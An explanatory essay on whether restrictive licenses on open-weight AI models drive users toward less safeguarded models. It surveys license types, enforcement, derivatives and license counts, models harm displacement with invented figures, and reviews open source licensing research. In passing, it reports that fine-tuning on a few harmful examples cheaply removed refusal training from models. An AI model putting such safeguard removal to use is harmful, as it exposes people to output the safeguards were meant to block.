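# Do restrictive AI model licenses push users toward less safeguarded models?

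## What model licenses restrict and what safeguards do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that others can download and run it on their own machines. Developers commonly publish on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, each with a documentation page called a "model card". Many of these models come with a license. Some licenses allow almost any use, while others forbid certain purposes, such as surveillance or weapons work, or limit what businesses may do with the model. Critics of such restrictions argue that they drive users to models with fewer conditions and weaker protections, so that harmful use moves elsewhere instead of falling. But license conditions are legal and protections are technical, and a developer can impose strict conditions without building in any protections, or the reverse.

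A model can have downloadable weights without being open source. In a talk published in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University distinguished open weights, which means that people can get the trained parameters, from open source, which also requires the code, the data and a license that guarantees the freedom to use, study, modify and share. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. An "open source license" on a model therefore describes the legal text and doesn't show how much the developer has disclosed about how the model was made.

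### Permissive licenses

A permissive license allows any use, including commercial use, with only minor conditions. The Apache License 2.0 is the most common one on AI models. Its second section grants a broad right to copy, modify and redistribute the work, and its fourth lists the conditions for redistribution, mainly that users keep the notices. The MIT license is shorter and also requires users to keep its notice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that Apache grants an express patent license and ends it for a licensee who starts a patent suit over the work, while MIT has neither term. Neither license is "copyleft", which means neither requires derivatives (models made by fine-tuning, merging or otherwise adapting a published one) to carry the same license as the original.

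The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, cannot approve a license that bans weapons work, because its definition forbids discrimination against any field of endeavor. Some developers still publish a use policy alongside a permissive license. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a usage policy on its website, but the model cards do not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's grant of rights leaves no legal room for such a policy and often overrides it. In any case, someone choosing a model from its card would see only the permissive license, so Apache-licensed Qwen models count as permissive for the question of what drives users away.

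In 2025, the Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW, a single permissive license written for AI models that covers weights, code, data and documentation. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that it would use the license for future releases in four model families. By August, 12 groups of publishers had put out 48 groups of releases under it (OpenMDW, 2026).

### Use restrictions

A use restriction is a license term that forbids stated purposes. The best-known licenses built around such terms are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the first proposal to 2018. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) made the fullest early case for the idea in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, which first circulated in 2020. Ethical guidelines for AI were multiplying at the time, but nobody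 could enforce them. Developers worried about misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI did at first with the full version of its text generator GPT-2, or publish it with no conditions. A license with "behavioral use clauses" gave them a middle option, in which anyone could have the model but had to agree not to use it for listed purposes.

The license for BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, allows people to build on the model but forbids uses such as breaking the law, generating or spreading verifiably false information, and predicting whether a person will commit fraud or another crime. The image generator Stable Diffusion and many of its derivatives used similar licenses.

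Meta's license for its Llama 3.2 models also restricts use, but does so by requiring users to follow a separate Acceptable Use Policy, "which is hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". Earlier versions of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, came with a Prohibited Use Policy that formed part of the terms of use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote a license agreement with a list of use restrictions attached.

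The lists of prohibited uses overlap a good deal. In the comparison by Chae and colleagues, the policies for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion all forbid harm to others, breaches of law and deception. DeepSeek's list also includes military use, Gemma's includes sexually explicit material, and Stable Diffusion's covers medical and legal uses. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types and found that nearly all of them prohibit a use outright, with few graded conditions. An ordinary business has little reason to object to a ban on fraud, but it may have more reason to worry about a clause on automated decisions or medical advice whose scope is unclear. The same is true of a policy that the license only links to, since the developer can change the linked text later, as Toscano pointed out in his Open Source Initiative talk.

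### Commercial restrictions

A commercial restriction forbids business use or attaches conditions to it. The simplest form is a noncommercial license. The first Llama, released in February 2023, was for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has published models under a Creative Commons noncommercial license with an added list of forbidden uses, so those models carry both commercial and use restrictions.

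Other licenses include restrictions that apply only to businesses above a certain size. Under the Llama 3.2 license, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse. As worded, the clause applies to a handful of very large firms but not to a startup that passes the threshold years later. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* repeats the clause. A license that Alibaba wrote for some Qwen models sets the threshold at 100 million users. A developer can also base the threshold on revenue.

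A license's name is a poor guide to its terms. Some of Moonshot's Kimi models and some models from the French company Mistral carry a "Modified MIT License". The industry analyst firm RedMonk argues in its count of licenses, *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, that the modifications make it neither MIT nor open source.

Llama 4's use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, also withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals living in the European Union and companies based there, though people there may still use products that contain these models. A European firm may therefore pass over Llama 4 because of where it is based, rather than because of use restrictions or ordinary commercial terms. Llama also combines a use policy with a user threshold, so a developer who leaves it for an Apache-licensed model could be avoiding either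 one.

### Gating

Gating requires users to request access to a model before they can download it. On Hugging Face, a model's publisher can turn gating on, and users must then log in and submit their requests through a browser. According to the instructions for gating a collection of models in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site by default approves everyone who agrees to share contact details, but the publisher can choose to review requests by hand. To get Llama from Meta, users must provide personal information, accept the license and wait for a review that can take a few days.

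Developers that gate access to a model can reject users who accept all of its license terms. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* (hallowheart), a user who gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China asked Meta to reconsider a rejected request for its image model SAM 3. The user promised to follow the license and use the model for noncommercial research. The post includes no reason for the rejection. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that gating can delay or prevent access, which users may dislike even if they have no objection to the license.

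### Who can enforce the terms

Only the owner of the rights in a model, or someone the owner designates, can enforce its license. Someone harmed by a forbidden use therefore depends on the developer to act. Contractor and colleagues name two grounds on which the developer can sue, infringement of intellectual property and breach of contract, and both are less secure for model weights than for ordinary software.

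A developer can sue for copyright infringement only if copyright protects the model's weights. Courts treat source code as copyrightable, but copyright requires a human author, and training produces weights automatically. Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent and think copyright is less likely to protect weights than code. If courts decide that it doesn't protect weights, the developer has to rely on contract to enforce the license.

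To enforce a use restriction as a contract, a developer must show that the user agreed to it or at least had notice of it. An open source license avoids this problem because it works as a one-sided grant of permission, which nobody has to agree to receive. US courts have been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). Gating downloads helps because it leaves a record that a named account accepted the license. The Llama license also purports to bind anyone who uses the model, including people who get a copy from somewhere other than Meta's gate, but a court is less certain to accept mere use as agreement than a click.

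A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model usually cannot see how people use it on their own computers, and Chae and colleagues count this among the main reasons to doubt that use policies work. Ending a user's license also does not delete the model files they have downloaded.

### What happens to derivatives

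Most open-weight models are adaptations of other models, so it matters whether the original license's terms also apply to derivatives. Under Apache or MIT, the maker of a derivative must keep the notices but can otherwise choose new terms. Llama's terms do apply to derivatives, and the license in Meta's repository requires anyone who distributes one to supply a copy of the agreement, display the words "Built with Llama", and keep an attribution notice in every copy. BLOOM's license also permits derivatives but forbids the same uses of them.

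In practice, developers do not always follow license terms. RedMonk notes that some makers of models trained using Llama have labeled them Apache, which grants rights the makers do not hold. In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found that fine-tuned and merged models on Hugging Face often carry more permissive licenses than the models they came from. They point out that a more permissive label is not always a breach, because the original terms may allow it. Sometimes two licenses apply at once. DeepSeek made several "distilled" models by training other developers' smaller models on the output of its own large model, and each is covered by both the MIT license and the license of the original small model.

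Incorrect license labels make the effect of licenses harder to measure. A download counted as Apache-licensed may be a Llama derivative, and its user may wrongly believe that Llama's use policy no longer applies.

### Safeguards

A safeguard is a technical measure that makes harmful output less likely. Before training, developers can filter the data, for example by removing detailed material on biological weapons, so that the model never learns it. After the main training, they can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. They either show it examples of such requests with suitable refusals, or train it toward whichever of two answers people or another AI system judged safer. Testers then try to get past the refusals, and the developer trains the model again on what they find. A separate program can also screen requests and answers while the model runs.

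The last measure depends on who operates the model. A model host, a company that runs open-weight models for others, can keep a filter in place for all its customers, but people who download the weights can leave it out. The effects of data filtering and refusal training are part of the weights themselves, though further training can weaken the refusals, and a model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to its derivatives. The disclosure form that Chae and colleagues propose for model publishers has a box for this, including a line for how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards.

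How a model's safeguards work doesn't depend on its license. If a developer replaced a model's use policy with Apache 2.0 and left the weights alone, the model would still refuse the same requests. Adding a use policy wouldn't change its behavior either. A license changes what users may lawfully do, but it only influences people who read it, care about it or fear a lawsuit. Until somebody removes them, safeguards affect what the model produces for everyone, including people who have never seen the license.

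Any combination of the two is possible:

| | Stronger safeguards | Weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictive license** | A chat model with trained refusals, under the Llama license | A derivative of that model whose maker has trained the refusals away; the Llama terms still cover it |
| **Permissive license** | A model with filtered training data and trained refusals, under Apache 2.0 | A model with no safety training, under MIT |

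The table lists kinds of release rather than named models because placing a named model in a column would require testing its behavior. The critics' argument holds only if users move from the top left cell (restrictive license, stronger safeguards) to the bottom right (permissive license, weaker safeguards). A user who switches from a restrictively licensed model to a permissively licensed one with good refusals gets different legal terms but loses no safeguards. A user who wants harmful output can ignore the license and move along the top row, from a model to a derivative with its safeguards removed.

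Models with restrictive licenses could still have stronger safeguards in practice, if the developers who write use policies also spend more on safety. Model cards are not enough to show whether they do. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for safety-related words and found more of them on cards from Meta and Google than on those for Qwen. But many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying what had been tested. The length of a safety section reflects how much the developer documented, so a model with a short section may refuse harmful requests just as reliably as one with a long section.

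### How common each kind of license is

The answer depends heavily on which models one counts.

| Count | Models covered | No license | Permissive or open source licenses | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, January 2024 | 174,163 with a license | Left out | Apache 38.1%, MIT 17.5% | RAIL 24.0%, Llama 2 about 2% |
| Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | 15.0% | 61.4% | 21.2% |
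| RedMonk, May 2026 | About 2.9 million | Almost 70% | Over two thirds of those with a license | OpenRAIL, the largest RAIL family, ranks third |
| Oderinwale and colleagues, July 2026 | 2.95 million | About 78% | Not given | Not given |

Models on the site usually have no license. By RedMonk's figures, licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative cover roughly a fifth of all models, and Apache covers about 2.5 times as many as MIT. Two months later, Oderinwale and colleagues found a noticeably smaller licensed share, 637,980 models. Neither source explains the difference. Eleven licenses made up 90% of the licenses recorded in the later count, so the many custom licenses matter less than their number suggests.

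The most downloaded models look quite different. In the sample of 500, 85% state a license, and 106 models refer to a use policy. Of those, 89 have a custom license with the policy built in, such as the Llama license, RAIL or DeepSeek's agreement, and the other 17 are Gemma models. The study counts the Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, as permissive because their model cards do not mention Alibaba's policy. Including them would nearly double the share of models with use policies, to about 40%. The study does not give a separate total for commercial restrictions, and it includes Llama's user threshold under custom licenses.

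RAIL licenses, which once looked likely to become the norm, have lost ground to permissive ones. They covered 209 repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face stores models) in September 2022, about 1% of those with a license. In January 2024 McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700, second only to Apache. Much of the growth came from image generators, after Stable Diffusion adopted the license. RAIL ranked only fourth by downloads at the time of that count, and by May 2026 it had fallen behind MIT in number of models too. TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reported in August that a Hugging Face study found fairly permissive licenses on more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters.

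Model counts are a weak measure of what people use. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the same Hugging Face study, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 1.5% of the site's model repositories account for 99.2% of its downloads, and 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

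## The argument that license restrictions displace use

The argument that restrictive licenses move harmful use elsewhere has four premises:

1. The license deters some people who would have used the model.
2. They move to a permissively licensed model. They do not turn to a closed service, buy a separate license or give up.
3. That model has weaker safeguards.
4. Harmful use therefore fails to fall, or rises.

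The fourth premise does not follow from the other three without figures on how many people switch models and how many stop the restricted use. A license that sends some people to a less safe model can still reduce harm if enough others stop. Criminologists study a similar question when they test whether policing one street moves crime to the next.

### Who has argued for it and against it

Most writers make only part of the argument, or make it about something other than licenses. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest, arguing that severe limits on access to AI models, with no supervised alternative, push people into informal channels and toward providers outside Western regulation. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organizations suspected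 or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. In both examples, people got around a ban to use the banned product itself. Someone who evades a model license in this way keeps using the same model, so the license displaces use only if people switch to a different one.

Some developers have made a similar prediction about safeguards. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved in an open source project for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The project's leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography. One leader expected that somebody would copy the code without the filter and that users would follow, leaving a community with ethical guidelines and moderators for one with neither. "So you're kind of shooting yourself in the foot," the leader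 said. The leader had a stake in the project. The forecast also concerned a technical limit rather than a license, so if it is right, a change of license would not bring those users back.

The claims about licenses themselves mostly concern businesses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, suggests that developers who want as many commercial users as possible may avoid use restrictions, because a client's cautious lawyers could recommend a model without them. In April 2025, when Llama had several strong open-weight competitors, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that its license was limiting enough that it "could be the deciding factor for using something else". Even Contractor and colleagues, who favor use restrictions, acknowledge research finding that permissive licenses attracted more contributors to open source software projects and may have led people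 to abandon rival projects with stricter terms. All of this supports the first premise and some of it supports the second, but none of these writers claims that harm rises.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, argues that trying to comply with ethical restrictions would push users toward proprietary software instead, according to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). It reasons that people hold so many different ethical views that nobody could comply with every restriction. For AI, proprietary software would mean closed services, which the second premise rules out.

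On the other side, Contractor and colleagues argue that use restrictions reduce harm because companies review the licenses of their tools and are likely to comply to avoid expensive lawsuits. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the license as a "carrier of norms", through which a developer tells the public how to use a model. If either is right, a license can reduce harm among people who keep using the model.

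McDuff and colleagues point out that some developers would not release their models at all without use restrictions. In those cases, a restrictive license adds a model to the market, and it is a mistake to compare the restricted release with a permissive one that would not have happened.

Another response is to add restrictions to the licenses of alternative models. *The AI Kill Switch*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, calls for investors to examine license terms and for governments to develop international licensing standards. It predicts that Chinese developers will face pressure to adopt standard responsible-AI provisions. People deterred by one license would then have fewer unrestricted models to choose from. But the plan needs nearly every leading developer to take part, and it cannot recall permissively licensed models that people have already downloaded.

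### Whom a license deters

The people most likely to do harm are probably the least likely to care about a license. In *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI*, ldodds (2022) writes, "Bad actors can and will ignore licences." The post adds that most of the harm may already have happened by the time a developer discovers a breach. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) points out that offenders may be hard to identify or may live in countries that don't enforce licenses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) expects most such licenses to face an "uphill battle" over enforceability, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A scammer who already uses Llama therefore has little reason to switch to another model because of its license.

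Klyman expects companies to comply because of the legal risk, but expects little change in the behavior of the average individual. Some companies may avoid a model even though their planned use is harmless. Llama 2's use policy, for example, forbade uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked death or injury, but did not define heavy machinery. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands, which Meta could plausibly treat as a violation. A cautious company might pick another model, but this would not displace any deliberate misuse.

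The claim that restrictive licenses push users to other models is most plausible for ordinary users, who matter least to the usual worry about misuse. The critics' argument can still hold, but only if ordinary users also cause some harm, for example by relying on bad medical advice, and cause more of it on the model they move to.

### Where they go

People who reject a license have several options besides a permissively licensed model, including getting different terms. The license for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released in July 2026, requires a company to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter by the end of that month. Some may have fallen below the threshold and others may have signed an agreement, but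 the clause did not drive either group to another model.

Others may turn to a closed service, which could reduce harm because its developer can cut off people who misuse it, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes. Closed services have their own use policies, so they are a poor option for users who want to avoid use restrictions, but a business that objects only to Llama's user threshold may find one acceptable.

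A company that rejects Llama over its license could choose another Western model rather than a Chinese one. In May 2025, Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* argued that the Llama and Gemma licenses were likely to stop some IT departments from approving those models. It also argued that many Western companies refused to use Qwen and DeepSeek models because they were Chinese, even under a permissive license and on the companies' own machines. Those companies could still use permissively licensed Western models, such as Microsoft's Phi, OLMo and some of Mistral's. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the author works on OLMo and calls the evidence on Chinese models hearsay.

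### Whether the alternative is less safe

A permissive license does not weaken a model's refusals, so the third premise needs some other link between licenses and safeguards. One link, according to Klyman, is that developers often use their policies to guide safety work. For example, OpenAI reduced the amount of policy-violating material in GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse some forbidden requests, and the risks that Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid match the prohibitions in its license. Klyman also expects developers to spend less on refusals for uses that few policies forbid. A developer that has written a use policy may therefore have done more safety training than one that hasn't. But a developer can also give its engineers a list of dangerous requests without putting it in the license.

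The difference in safeguards matters less for a determined attacker. Gomes cites experiments in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The attack worked on both the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. If someone can cheaply remove the safeguards from either of two models, switching between them changes little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns about such highly motivated people but adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. For those users, a model's built-in refusals still matter.

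Skilled malicious users gain little from switching models, and ordinary users who would gain from weaker safeguards mostly don't want harmful output. All of the first three premises are most plausible for people in between, who might misuse a model if it were easy but would also obey a license. This group may be small, which would weaken the critics' argument.

### Diversion ratios and leakage

Economists who study competition measure switching with a diversion ratio. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define it as the fraction of consumers leaving one product after a price increase who switch to a particular other product. If 100 people leave product A and 60 of them switch to product B, the diversion ratio from A to B is 60%. For small price changes, it equals the gain in B's sales divided by the loss in A's sales.

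Researchers can estimate a diversion ratio by surveying people who switched or by asking customers for their second choice. The two methods can give different results because the ratio describes the people who leave because of a particular change. A price increase drives away customers who care about price, while withdrawing a product forces everyone to choose again. Asking all Llama users what they would use if Llama disappeared would therefore not show where people go because of its license. Users who object to the license may care more about legal terms than other users do and choose differently.

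Climate policy uses a measure called the leakage rate, which tracks harm rather than the number of people who switch, as a diversion ratio does. Carbon leakage happens when a country limits its emissions and production moves abroad, raising emissions there. The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tons and other countries emit 30 more as a result, leakage is 30% and the policy still prevents 70 tons. If leakage exceeds 100%, the policy increases total emissions. This can happen even when only part of the production moves, if the foreign factories are dirty enough.

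### When displacement increases harm

The same reasoning gives a formula for licenses. For each group of users, the change in harm is:

**N × d × (s × hA − hR)**

N is the number of people in the group who would use the model without the restriction, and d is the share of them whom the restriction deters. The diversion ratio, s, is the share of deterred people who move to the less restricted alternative. Each user does harm hR with the restricted model and hA with the alternative, measured in the same units over the same period.

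Each person who leaves the restricted model removes harm hR, and each who then moves to the alternative adds harm hA. If s is the share of those leaving who move to the alternative, total harm rises only when s exceeds the break-even share, hR/hA. If the alternative is twice as harmful per user, harm rises when more than half of those who leave move to it. If it is equally harmful or safer, switching cannot raise total harm. The leakage rate, s × hA/hR, is 100% at the break-even share.

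The following numbers are invented. They describe a license that reduces deliberate misuse but still increases total harm.

| | Malicious users | Ordinary users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users (N) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share the license deters (d) | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those who move to the alternative (s) | 50% | 80% |
| Harm per user on the restricted model (hR) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Harm per user on the alternative (hA) | 1.5 | 0.02 |
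| Break-even share (hR/hA) | 67% | 50% |
| Leakage rate | 75% | 160% |
| Change in harm | −50 | +60 |

The license deters 200 malicious users, who would have done 200 units of harm. Half of them move to the alternative and do 150 units there, so harm falls by 50. It also deters 10,000 ordinary users, who would have done 100 units of harm. 8,000 of them move and do 160 units, so harm rises by 60. Total harm rises by 10, from 2,000 to 2,010.

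The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If 75% of the departing ordinary users moved to the alternative instead of 80%, the two effects would cancel out. If the alternative were no more harmful for ordinary users than the restricted model, total harm would fall by 70. But if the license deterred only 2% of malicious users, as its skeptics might expect, their harm would fall by 5 and total harm would rise by 55. The objection that criminals ignore licenses therefore weakens the claim that licenses displace criminals, but it also removes most of the reduction in malicious harm that could offset the harm from ordinary users who switch.

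The formula leaves out people who stay and behave better because of the license, the effect Contractor and colleagues hope for. In the example, 90,000 ordinary users remain, and if the license reduced their average harm by just over 1%, that would cancel the increase of 10. The formula also treats everyone who does not move to the alternative as harmless afterward. This overstates the license's benefit, since people can misuse closed services too. A fuller version would add up the harm wherever users go.

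### Separating the license from other reasons to switch

Users may move from a restrictively licensed model to a permissively licensed one for reasons unrelated to the license, such as annoyance with refusals. SpeechMap, a project that tests models on controversial prompts, found in 2025 that xAI's Grok-3-beta answered 96.2% of them, compared with an average of 71.3% across models, according to Interconnects. If a user switched to a model that refused less often, and that model happened to have an Apache license, the license would appear to have caused the switch.

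Price can also lead users to switch models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared. Kimi K3 has a commercial restriction, so a company that adopts it to save money may be accepting stricter terms than those of an older Apache-licensed model. A count of moves to Chinese models therefore wouldn't show whether users had moved to looser or stricter licenses.

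Capability can also obscure the effect of licenses. According to Interconnects, Chinese open-weight models led in performance across the board by May 2025, and many also had permissive licenses. Growth in their downloads could reflect either advantage. Some companies avoid Chinese models because of their origin, so weak uptake of a permissively licensed Chinese model does not show that users are indifferent to licenses. Llama and Qwen differ in capability, license and national origin, so comparing their use does not isolate the effect of the license.

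### What a clean test needs

The ideal test would offer the same weights under four licenses: one with no restrictions, one with a use restriction, one with a commercial restriction, and one with both. Researchers could then tell which kind of restriction deterred users. The files, price, documentation, access process and host would all be the same. The host matters because hosts can add their own safeguards. SpeechMap found that an extra moderation layer on Microsoft's Azure cloud service blocked nearly 60% of its prompts.

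A developer could run this test by randomly assigning companies to different license terms before the public release. Researchers would then count how many companies in each group declined the model, which gives d, and record what those companies used instead, which gives s. They would also have to look for companies that accepted the restrictive license and ignored it. Releasing the model openly under both licenses would not work, because anyone could choose the permissive one. That would show which license people prefer, but not whether they would have left if the restrictive license had been the only option.

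To estimate the change in harm, researchers would also have to measure harm the same way on both models, and separately for malicious and ordinary users. Companies in a preview program can't represent scammers, who are unlikely to sign up for a study or report what they do. This kind of test could therefore settle the first two premises for businesses without settling the fourth.

A more practical option is to study developers that have changed the license on weights they had already published, comparing each model's downloads with those of similar models whose licenses stayed the same. The comparison is cleaner when the license was loosened. After a license is tightened, people who already have the model may be able to keep using it under the old terms, as ldodds points out, so downloads can fall while use continues. Even after a loosening, downloads could rise because the announcement attracted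 attention, and the figures would not show which models the new users had switched from.

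## What research on software licenses predicts

Open source licenses long predate published model weights, so researchers have had decades of projects to study, including some that changed license partway through. Most of the studies compare permissive licenses with copyleft ones. The best-known copyleft license, the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone use, change and sell a program, but whoever distributes a modified version must release its source code under the same terms. A milder version, the Lesser GPL, lets proprietary programs link to the code. Researchers usually call copyleft licenses "restrictive", although these licenses don't forbid any purpose or kind of business.

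### Which projects choose copyleft

In *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (2005), Lerner and Tirole treat a license as a bargain between a project's leader and the volunteers who might contribute. Volunteers fear "hijacking", in which a company adds proprietary code to their work and sells the result. Copyleft prevents this but limits the ways to make money from the project. A leader whose project already appeals to programmers has less need to offer that protection, so Lerner and Tirole expected copyleft mostly on projects with weaker appeal.

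They tested this on 38,610 projects listed in May 2002 on SourceForge, a website that hosts open source code. The GPL accounted for 72% of the licenses. A project for ordinary computer users had a 23% higher predicted probability of being entirely under GPL-style terms than a project for developers. Games were more likely to use copyleft licenses, and programs for proprietary operating systems were less likely to.

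These patterns make it hard to tell how a license affects a project's success. A game under the GPL and a programming library under a permissive license have different audiences, and would attract different numbers of contributors whatever their licenses. Lerner and Tirole compared the 9,257 projects with recorded activity. Projects entirely under GPL-style licenses averaged 2.7 registered developers and 9.3 bug reports, while the others averaged 3.5 developers and 13.0 bug reports. Bug reports partly measure use, because people have to run a program to find its faults. After Lerner and Tirole adjusted for audience, topic and other features, the gaps were about 0.6 developers and 4.2 bug reports. They warned that the adjustments only partly remove the differences between projects.

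### Effects on users and contributors

People who download a model resemble a program's users more than its contributors. *Impacts of License Choice and Organizational Sponsorship on User Interest* (Stewart, Ammeter and Maruping, 2006) measured user interest by tracking subscriber counts for 138 utilities, games and software development tools on the listing site Freshmeat. Permissively licensed projects attracted more interest over time, especially if they had a sponsor other than a for-profit company. The researchers expected the license to matter more for programs with a wide range of uses (a general-purpose AI model would be an extreme case), but they found no significant difference.

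The license had no significant overall effect on development activity in that sample. Among projects with nonprofit sponsors, though, copyleft went with less development.

*Determinants of open source software project success* (Subramaniam, Sen and Nelson, 2009) followed projects over time and found that copyleft licenses hurt success overall. Copyleft projects attracted less interest from developers but more from users who were not developers. This conflicts with the Freshmeat result, possibly because many Freshmeat subscribers were themselves programmers and the two studies therefore describe different people.

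Research on contributors is also divided. In *Open source software* (2007), Fershtman and Gandal measured output per contributor in 71 SourceForge projects and found it was much higher under less restrictive licenses. Their working paper, *The Determinants of Output Per Contributor in Open Source Projects*, attributes much of the gap to copyleft projects having many more contributors to divide the output among. They suggest that some programmers join for the status of appearing on the list of contributors and have little reason to do more once they are on it.

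In *Impact of license choice on Open Source Software development activity*, Colazo and Fang (2009) expected copyleft to attract people who believe that software should be free. They studied 62 SourceForge projects, 44 of them under copyleft, over an average of three years. The copyleft projects had more developers, more coding activity and faster development. Colazo and Fang had also expected developers to stay longer, but developers were 27% more likely to leave a copyleft project. This last result is less certain than the others because, in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) cite the study as finding the reverse.

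The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. A project that attracts many casual contributors will have a large membership and low output per member, so Fershtman and Gandal's results are compatible with Colazo and Fang's. Neither fits well with Lerner and Tirole, who found fewer developers on copyleft projects in a sample more than 100 times as large. The two smaller studies covered only 62 and 71 projects, so a few unusually large communities could account for the difference.

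### Why license choice is not random

A project leader picks a license with the project's prospects in mind, and programmers then pick projects partly by license. Belenzon and Schankerman (2008) found in *Motivation and Sorting in Open Source Software Innovation* that developers sort strongly by license type, project size and corporate sponsorship. If the most committed volunteers prefer copyleft, copyleft projects may do well because those volunteers joined them.

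*The Determinants of Open Source Quality* (Popovici, 2007) measured how quickly 317 SourceForge projects fixed 1,711 bugs. Projects under GPL-style licenses fixed bugs at a rate 30% to 50% higher than the others, after many adjustments. But a project leader who expects difficult programming problems may choose the GPL to keep competitors from taking the solution, so the difficulty of the work could distort the comparison by affecting both the license and the speed.

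To deal with this, Popovici used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence the choice of license but should not otherwise affect how quickly people fix bugs. The two instruments were the human language the programmers worked in and the license on the leader's previous project. The advantage of GPL-style licenses disappeared with either one. Popovici found that these licenses slowed repairs when the instrument was language and had no effect when it was the earlier license. But language predicts the license only weakly, and a leader who keeps starting similar projects may face similar bugs each time, so Popovici describes the evidence against GPL-style licenses as weak.

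Jahanshahi and colleagues compared about 23,600 projects before and after a license change, using the year after each project adopted its first license and the year after it adopted its latest one. Projects that moved to permissive terms had 10% higher odds of gaining downstream projects (other software that depends on them) than projects that moved the other way. This is the study's closest measure of adoption, and the effect is small.

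The effects on development varied by programming language. After a move to permissive terms, projects in C and C++ had 23% lower odds of an increase in code changes, while Python projects had about twice the odds of an increase in the number of files. Communities built around copyleft apparently respond differently from those used to permissive licenses. The license and the other factors in the model explained only 2% to 9% of the variation in each outcome.

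The comparison includes projects that loosened their license terms and projects that tightened them, but no group that kept the same license. Its "restrictive" category includes some Creative Commons licenses that only require attribution. Whatever led a project to change its license, such as a new business plan, may also have affected its growth.

### Where the copyleft comparison breaks down

Copyleft obligations usually begin when someone distributes a program. A bank can modify GPL software and run it internally without publishing its changes, but a model license that bans automated credit decisions would restrict the bank as soon as it used the model to make them. Studies of copyleft may therefore miss the effect of use restrictions on organizations that never distribute what they build.

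Copyleft can also burden businesses more than a clear use restriction does, so it could easily deter more of them. A software company that builds on GPL code may have to publish its own source code, while an honest company gives up nothing by complying with a ban on fraud.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, a stricter license can attract contributors because copyleft protects their work from hijacking. A use restriction may appeal to programmers who share its aims, but it doesn't protect their work from a competitor. The model also places every license on a single scale from permissive to restrictive, so it can't represent a license that lets any company sell the work but forbids using it for surveillance.

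### "Good, not Evil"

The JSON license is a closer parallel to a use restriction. Douglas Crockford attached it to software for JSON, a common format for exchanging data. It is the MIT license with one extra sentence, which SPDX's *JSON License* reproduces: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

Several organizations that distribute software refused to accept the clause. In a Debian mailing-list thread, *Re: use of json.org in biojava3-ws* (2012), one participant called it a joke that no court would take seriously. Another replied that discussions on Debian's legal list had always ended in agreement that the license was not free software, and that Google had rejected it from its code-hosting site. In Red Hat's *Review Request*, a reviewer for Fedora, another version of Linux, objected to a web server package because of the clause. The copyright holder had already declined Fedora's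 request to change "shall" to "should", which would have turned the requirement into a suggestion. Izdebski (2019) confirmed on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora still did not allow the license.

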